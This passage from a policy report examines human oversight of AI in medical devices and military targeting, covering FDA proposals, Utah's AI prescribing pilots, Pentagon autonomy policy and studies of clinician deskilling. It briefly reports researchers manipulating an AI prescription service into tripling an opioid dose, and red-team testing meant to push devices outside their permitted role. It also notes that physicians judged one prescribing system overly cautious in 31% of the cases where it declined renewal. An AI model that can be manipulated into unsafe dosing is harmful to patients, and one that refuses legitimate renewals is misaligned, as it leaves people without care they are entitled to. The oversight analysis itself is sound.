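The fourth condition is weak because it covers what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, without requiring evidence that they do it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors given flawed advice could check it but still did worse than those given sound advice. A developer could satisfy the condition with clear documentation that busy clinicians never open. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet it. Those tests would help if they measured whether clinicians noticed wrong advice.

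### Grading risk by action and harm

Generative AI, including language models, is harder to fit into these rules. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some reasons: users can ask such a device almost anything, it may answer similar questions differently, and its behaviour can change when another company updates the underlying model.

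In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

The FDA suggests grading each function on two scales. The first is how far the software goes towards acting. Its lowest level is information that does not point to any particular action, such as a heart risk score. The higher levels are, in order, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second scale is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

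Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples of how risk varies by use. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advising a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk even though the software only supplies information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

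Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels measured only how much the computer did, so the antibiotic and the stroke treatment would have ranked together, but the second scale separates them. The FDA also anticipates some ways of disguising what a product does. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive, and assessors would consider how a long conversation might drift from general information into telling a patient what to do. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as a harm, so a device could not score well through caution alone.

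Companies can't yet tell from the grid what they have to do. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not said which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

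### Examining a device like a clinician

The FDA wants to assess chatbots by adapting the method examiners use for doctors, because nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask. Examiners can't test a doctor on everything either, so they test a sample of what the doctor knows and then observe supervised practice.

The first stage would be benchmarking, a large set of tests without patients. It would cover ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, indicates uncertainty, asks useful follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and works equally well for different groups. Testers would also try to make it act outside its permitted role. A device that carries out tasks in several steps would have to stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

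The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care while hiding its output from the people providing that care
- testing it on actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

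Riskier devices would need stronger evidence, and many could avoid a prospective study.

This leaves a gap for devices that support a clinician, because only a prospective study is sure to show what clinicians do with the output. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored far below the model alone. A benchmark would have recorded only the model's score, but a hospital that bought the system for its doctors would have got performance closer to the doctors' score. The FDA does want benchmarks to probe automation bias, but that does not measure how accurate the clinician and the device are together. A benchmark tests more of what the patient will receive when the device acts alone, so the proposal suits such devices better than ones that advise.

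Unlike a doctor who has passed an examination, a device can also change suddenly when a supplier updates its model. The FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks after changes and has asked how manufacturers could detect those a supplier makes. It has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring devices to market, strongly favours that exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good where errors are common and soon obvious, but weaker where they are rare or take years to come to light, such as missed cancers in scans that software has cleared. In both cases, the first patients bear the harm from any failures that monitoring finds.

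### Devices that act within limits

In 2018, well before language models became common, the FDA authorised autonomous diagnosis in one narrow field. The software, IDx-DR, screens adults with diabetes for retinal damage that can lead to blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in a year. No specialist has to interpret the photographs first. The specialist can later correct a false positive, but after a false negative the patient may go home with the disease unnoticed.

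UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin within limits that a health professional sets for each patient. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the health professional chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the software calculates instructions from the plan.

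For example, a plan might start a patient on 10 units, add two whenever her average morning reading over three days is too high, and never go above 40. If her readings are high this week, UpDoc can tell her to take 12 units without waiting for an appointment or for the clinician to approve that dose, because the clinician has already approved the rule.

Patients can talk to UpDoc in ordinary language, but the language model does not decide whether to change a dose, according to Digital Health Insights. The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company later add languages, insulin products and other features without altering the core dosing decisions. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, always giving the same dose for the same inputs. This stops an odd reply from the model becoming a dosing error, but it can't correct a wrong input. If the software misheard a reading of 118 as 180,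 it could apply the clinician's rule correctly and still recommend too much insulin.

The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin system. The company supplied usability studies and software tests, but the decision summary lists no clinical studies. The clearance is therefore much stronger evidence that people can operate the system safely than that it improves their health.

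### Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026 the state of Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic automate repeat prescriptions. A state office can temporarily suspend particular rules so that companies can try out AI that would otherwise conflict with them. The software checks the old prescription and asks about side effects and changes in the patient's health. It can renew roughly 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start or change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

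Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a plan to loosen human review in three phases. First, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. Doctronic will then check 10% of cases, and finally sample cases at random.

Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time review for the first 250 patients and review afterward for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would mean far more real-time reviews. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, doctors would see on average little more than one case per drug on the list, too few to reveal a problem with any of them. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according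 to the Hungarian news site Origo, so the autonomous phases were still only planned.

Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, bringing the share accepted by at least one physician to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because renewals that the first physician had accepted were not reviewed again. Physicians considered the software overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

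The software and a physician can also agree when both are missing the same information. According to a comment in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the software can't. A physician who reads only what the software collected can't measure it either, so the two could agree on a renewal that a blood pressure measurement would have called into question.

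Sampling will protect patients differently from approval. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are unsafe. A random 10% sample would contain one unsafe renewal on average, with a 35% chance of containing none. A review done after the prescription has gone out can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but it does little for a patient whose own renewal was a mistake. The pharmacist would then be the last professional able to stop the mistaken renewal.

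The pilot has met opposition from doctors. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and it called for an immediate suspension. Eleven of the 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the pilot and later set up a joint working group with the board. About three months after the launch, the state office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack.

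Utah has kept some control. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report every month how often its software and physicians agree, and allows the office to end the agreement at any time for any reason.

A second Utah pilot, with Nolla Health, goes further by letting the software write a first prescription. It is open to adults with mild or moderate acne and covers only certain topical drugs. Patients answer questions for about 15 minutes and scan their faces. A clinician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, and after that human involvement falls to weekly reviews, according to Digital Trends. Nolla claims that clinicians approve more than 97% of the software's prescriptions. A rate that high could mean that the prescriptions are good or that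 the clinicians barely check them.

Acne is a sensible place to start, since a mistake with a cream usually does less harm than one with insulin. But Utah can suspend only its own rules, and the Doctronic agreement explicitly leaves federal law in force. Under the FDA's guidance, software is a device if it gives patients treatment recommendations or analyses pictures of skin for a medical purpose, so the FDA may still have its own requirements even if the state gives permission.

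### The European duty of oversight

In the United States, software that a clinician can easily check may be exempt from medical device regulation. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

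The Act does not require a person to approve every output, so an autonomous system could comply if someone can monitor it and step in. Whether hospital staff would have time to do so depends on how many systems and patients each of them has to watch.

The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which under the original Act included medical devices. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it sets no standard for targeting software.

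### Human judgment and human control

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but most of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that work under human supervision, such as those that intercept incoming missiles, are exempt from that review.

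According to the Congressional Research Service, the "appropriate" level of human judgment can vary with the weapon, the kind of fighting and the task. A person can exercise that judgment beforehand, in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it in flight.

Many campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area of desert for two hours and destroy any radar stations it finds. She has judged that radars are lawful targets, that the area contains few civilians and that the sensor is reliable enough. Those judgments could be enough under the American policy, but a strict version of meaningful human control would also require someone to understand the circumstances of each attack and be able to stop it.

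The two standards can overlap, because some supporters of meaningful control would accept tight limits on the area, duration and type of target. No definition is generally accepted. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, favours a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

Decision support falls largely outside the directive because it does not fire weapons. If an officer selects a target that software proposed and a crew then launches a missile at it, the missile is not an autonomous weapon, even if the software chose which objects the officer saw, ranked them and recommended the missile. Under the directive, the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was a human operator selecting targets. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind him, but neither sets a minimum review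 time or lists sources he must open.

The FDA would treat medical software comparable to Maven differently. Such software would fail the FDA's first condition because it analyses images, and its fourth because it advises on urgent, critical decisions. Having too little time to check the machine is a reason for more regulation in medicine, but often a reason to buy the machine for targeting. Armed forces can reply that a slow decision may get their own soldiers killed. That justifies speed in some attacks, such as those on a missile launcher about to fire, but it is a poor reason to hurry the review of a building that has stood in the same place for years.

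### Doctrine, orders and a supplier's conditions

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report in The Straits Times quotes a new chapter on the future. In current practice, a human in the loop initiates actions. The chapter describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

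The phrase "initiates actions" could cover anything from moving a camera to firing a missile, which would need very different safeguards. The chapter also describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions that involve AI but does not supply them.

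Two months later, President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update, but noted that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

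The 90 days had run out by late September. October and December accounts of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous systems do not mention a revised directive. This is only weak evidence that the directive had not appeared, because the Pentagon had also kept quiet about the new doctrine.

Anthropic, which supplies the Claude model that runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The resulting dispute with the Pentagon led Trump to order federal agencies to stop using Claude.

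Anthropic's condition is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows a weapon to make the final selection of a target if senior officials have approved the weapon. But the condition would not have affected most current uses of Claude, because a person approves each strike that Maven helps to prepare. It also would not have protected the school in Minab, where people made the decision using an outdated record.

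The Pentagon is also changing who buys and develops autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Officials aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

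Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The National Law Review says instead that the president can create it under existing law and then notify Congress, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The command would not by itself change who approves a strike, and many of its drones could be under remote human control, but it would make one organisation responsible for fielding unmanned systems quickly. The army already plans to speed up work on "autonomous fires" and other systems for fielding by the 2028 fiscal year, so the revised directive could soon cover many more weapons.

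### Who may act, and who reviews

The table compares the arrangements in this section. The later phases of the Utah pilots and the last row are plans.

| System | What the machine may do | Who reviews | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support outside device rules | Recommend | A health professional | Before she acts on the advice |
| IDx-DR eye screening | Decide whether to refer a patient | An eye specialist, for referred patients | After the referral |
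| UpDoc | Adjust insulin instructions within a plan | The clinician who set the plan | Before treatment starts, then through monitoring |
| Doctronic, phase 1 | Recommend a renewal | A licensed practitioner | Before every renewal |
| Doctronic, later phases | Renew a prescription | Physicians, for a sample of cases | Probably after the renewal |
| Nolla, first 100 patients | Propose a first acne prescription | A clinician | Before every prescription |
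| Nolla, afterwards | Issue a first acne prescription | Clinicians | Weekly |
| Maven | Propose targets and weapons | Staff and commanders | Before each strike |
| Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Select and attack targets | Senior officials for most weapons, and the commander who uses them | Before development and fielding, and before use |
| Future systems in the April 2026 doctrine | Initiate actions | A person who monitors | While the machine acts |

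## Arguments for and against designing for complementarity

Some arguments for complementary design depend on how accurate the machine is. Others, such as the need for a person to be accountable for mistakes, might still hold if the machine made fewer errors than any person.

### Different errors and different information

The simplest argument for complementary design is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can correct the other. There is good evidence that their mistakes differ. Zöller and colleagues, for example, found that when a doctor and a language model were both wrong, they seldom named the same disease. But correction also depends on the person keeping an independent view after seeing the machine's answer.

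It is often too much to expect people to catch an AI's errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Critics add that involving a person tends to lower accuracy when the machine is much better than they are. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments found this pattern on average. A better machine can also make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

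The criticism is strongest when the person and the machine judge the same evidence and the person has the last word, and weaker when the person has information the machine lacks. Patients' clinical histories improved radiologists' readings in the chest X-ray experiment, and radiologists in the Swedish screening trial recalled some women because of symptoms the women had reported.

The advantage of a person who has information the software lacks can shrink, since a hospital could give the software that information too. The person must also have the information in the first place. The staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab did not have the 2019 note about the building's new use, so their review added no information about it. The argument therefore supports giving reviewers their own sources of information, which costs more than giving them an approval button.

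### A division of work that goes out of date

A fixed division of work between people and machines depends on the strengths of each staying roughly the same. Margondai and colleagues find that when AI overtakes experts on a well-defined task, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or passing it within one or two years. They admit that several human advantages recorded in 2023 and 2024 narrowed or disappeared while they were writing.

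Clinical evidence arrives more slowly than new models. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result, on interval cancers, in 2026. A screening programme that waited for that result before copying the trial's division of scans would be relying on evidence about five-year-old software. Each better model also makes it harder for a clinician and model together to outperform the model alone.

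Supporters can reply that a hospital should compare clinicians and software again and adjust which cases each handles. This requires recent cases that both have judged. If software alone clears the normal scans, the hospital would have to keep sending some of them to clinicians to check whether the division of work still makes sense.

Some human tasks don't depend on which model is best. Margondai and colleagues distinguish between checking an output and deciding what counts as a good result. A new model may check scans better than a radiologist, but people would still have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

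### Does the person remain a usable fallback?

Another argument for keeping humans involved in the work is that someone has to take over if the machine breaks down or an enemy deceives it. That person must still be able to do the work without the machine. The best-known evidence on whether people keep this skill comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera.

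Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on randomly chosen dates. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

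They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the group still did nearly half of its colonoscopies without AI. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

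Other changes could explain it, because the comparison between the earlier and later months was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The mix of patients may also have changed, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

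Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually high one. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Skill loss could differ between doctors, but regression to the mean would also produce a fall to the same rate in both groups.

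Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues point out that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the change as before. This objection is weaker because doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, so the study could easily have missed a fall proportionally as large as the main one.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

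| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, and the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

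Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that ends when doctors no longer expect help. Even a temporary lapse would be a problem for the fallback argument, because a machine usually fails while people are still used to having it, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

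In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had any AI. In the later months, they found them in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. If AI made their unaided work worse, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, trials that compare alternating days with and without AI would overstate its benefit.

To serve as a fallback when a machine fails, people need to be skilled, but there must also be enough of them and they must notice the failure. The 18th Airborne Corps has too few targeting staff to replace its software, even if every one of them remained an excellent analyst. According to aviation research cited by Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A hospital that schedules days without AI gives its doctors practice at the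 manual task but not at noticing a failure, because they already know the machine is off.

### An officer's case for human judgment

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, uses his own mistake to argue that people should keep making the decisions to kill in close combat. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

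Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to work out which from context and behaviour while the enemy tries to mislead them. He thinks more data and computing power won't remove this limit. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there are fewer things to confuse with a target.

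His story is poor evidence that people judge these situations more accurately. He had experience, context and three sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. The Australian cadets were not good at reading intent either, and usually shot a man holding a camera in the sharper footage. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons rely on an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately and reasons well. In a reply to Heller, Bo disputes the opposite assumption, that autonomous weapons will become more accurate than any person could be.

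The story is better evidence for human accountability. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A machine could have logged the same error but could not have taken responsibility for it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Ramos could take responsibility for the order because he had the authority to refuse it and knew what it was based on. A person who approves a machine's proposal may have much less control and still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person closest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system and the organisation behind it.

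One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the aircraft lost reliable speed readings, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled it. They made serious errors, but the automation had also shaped their training and the situation they inherited.

Accountability can be an argument against complementary design as well as for it. If a radiologist signs hundreds of results that software has tagged normal, the hospital has someone to blame, but patients haven't necessarily received a second opinion. Accountability justifies keeping her only if she has enough time and information to affect the result.

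Doctors' organisations made a similar complaint in October 2026, when the FDA was collecting comments on generative AI devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers wanted technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

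On 9 November the American Medical Association said it would seek laws that protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

When the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use, device companies wanted it to rely on existing rules rather than add new duties, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA's August paper would at least prevent a device company from passing its duties to the supplier of the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

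The FDA makes companies prove that their devices are safe, but American courts, applying state law, mostly decide who pays when a patient is hurt. A patient's lawyer could still sue the doctor even if the company had met every FDA requirement.

The association's policy also leaves open the difficult case of a tool that gives wrong advice without being defective, as a tool that is right 95% of the time does in five of every 100 cases. If the law protected doctors who rejected advice but not those who reasonably followed it, rejecting advice would be legally safer. Doctors in four of the seven diagnostic studies already rejected too much good advice, so this protection could make doctor and tool together less accurate.

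Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers would be responsible for design and performance claims, hospitals for local testing and training, and clinicians for using the tool appropriately and checking it in proportion to the risk. The article also cites a World Health Organization survey of its European region in which fewer than one country in ten had liability standards for AI errors.

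The October dispute narrows the accountability argument but doesn't refute it. A doctor can be accountable for whether she checked a surprising result, but not for flaws in a model she couldn't inspect. Accountability also doesn't always require a person to take part in every decision. In UpDoc, the clinician who sets the dosing rule can be accountable for it without approving each dose.

### Redesigning oversight instead of abandoning it

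Military review has a more basic problem, because there may be too many decisions for anyone to control. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, argues that human approval can continue in name only once there are more targets than operators can review. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the required oversight, and that the policies could lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

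In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Summers accepts much of this criticism but argues instead that Western forces should redesign their oversight, because they cannot keep its current form while choosing targets at machine speed. He calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one commander must approve every strike in turn, whereas 20 reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each.

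Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgments should stay with people. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers imagines an enemy commander whom the force has located and could lawfully kill. The commander is in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, his compound is near an important cultural site, and he is about to leave. Even an accurate, lawful strike would probably end the talks. Summers thinks a person has to weigh these things and accept responsibility for the choice.

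He would also use AI to improve the review. It could show commanders relevant precedents, flag allies' concerns, and act as a "live red team" that looks for legal, ethical and strategic problems in each proposal. He concedes that AI can restrict the options before a commander sees any, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saved.

The red team Summers proposes would help only if it had different evidence from the system it was checking. A second AI reading the same targeting database would also have missed the school in Minab. The proposal is therefore better at catching faulty reasoning than errors in the database, unless the red team can also search outside it.

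Margondai and colleagues suggest testing whether any such review works by planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A headquarters could add false nominations to the queue, with a separate safeguard to remove them before anyone fires. If reviewers caught two in 20, their approval would be worth little, however much time they spent on it. The test would also help quantify the claim that review has become a formality.

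### If the machine were more accurate

Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against them even if they follow the rules of combat better than people do, because he thinks following rules does not replace a human capacity to act. For example, a soldier who is allowed to shoot an enemy may still decide not to. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are moral limits on how far people should systematise killing, whatever system they use.

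Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that accuracy also matters morally, because civilians die when soldiers misidentify them. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed weapons with suitable controls can improve compliance with the law of war. Wood (2025) considers modern autonomous weapons a step towards less brutal warfare. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, anyone who insists on a human decision has to explain why it justifies the additional deaths.

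The number of attacks matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose that easier targeting turns 100 strikes with a 10% error rate into 500 strikes with a 4% error rate. The number of mistaken strikes then rises from 10 to 20. Ethics & International Affairs' *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* raises the broader question of whether current practice is leading to a more violent future.

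The table applies the assumption of a more accurate machine to each argument.

| Argument | If the machine alone made fewer errors |
|---|---|
| For: people and machines fail differently | Holds only while people can still recognise some of the machine's errors |
| For: people have extra information | Holds until the machine has the same information |
| For: people are a fallback | Holds, because an accurate machine can still break down or be deceived |
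| For: a person can answer for the decision | Holds if that person has real control |
| For: some decisions to kill belong to people | Holds, because it does not rest on accuracy |
| Against: people lower accuracy | Becomes stronger |
| Against: strengths shift with each model | Holds while models keep changing |
| Against: review becomes a formality | Becomes stronger, because reviewers find errors less often |
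| Against: people absorb blame without control | Holds, because it concerns control |

### Three alternatives

One alternative is full automation within limits, where a person sets the conditions and the machine decides every case that meets them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The approach suits threats that are easy to recognise and arrive too fast for people to respond, such as incoming missiles. It can be dangerous when friendly aircraft enter the same airspace, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

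In medicine, the case for limited automation is often about access. In *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an emergency physician argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care at all, for example when they can't get a prescription refilled. For them, an AI that is slightly worse than a doctor could still be a large improvement. The physician, who works for a company that sells such services, also reports that researchers manipulated one AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. A maximum dose that the AI cannot change would have prevented this, which is a reason to enforce limits outside the model.

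Role separation, which radiologists have proposed for reading scans, prevents the machine's answer from swaying the person and makes responsibility clearer. But it also removes the second look that catches a different kind of mistake, and people lose practice on the cases they no longer see.

The third alternative is to reserve some decisions for people, however accurate the machine is. ARI, an American advocacy group, calls on Congress in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) to set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions. A quick approval could easily satisfy that minimum unless the law also specifies what the person must know and be able to do. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) wants the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement, rather than focus on what an operator can do once the weapon is active.

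An armed force could use all three. It could let a ship's guns intercept missiles automatically, let software sort satellite images that analysts never open, and require a commander to decide on any strike near civilians.
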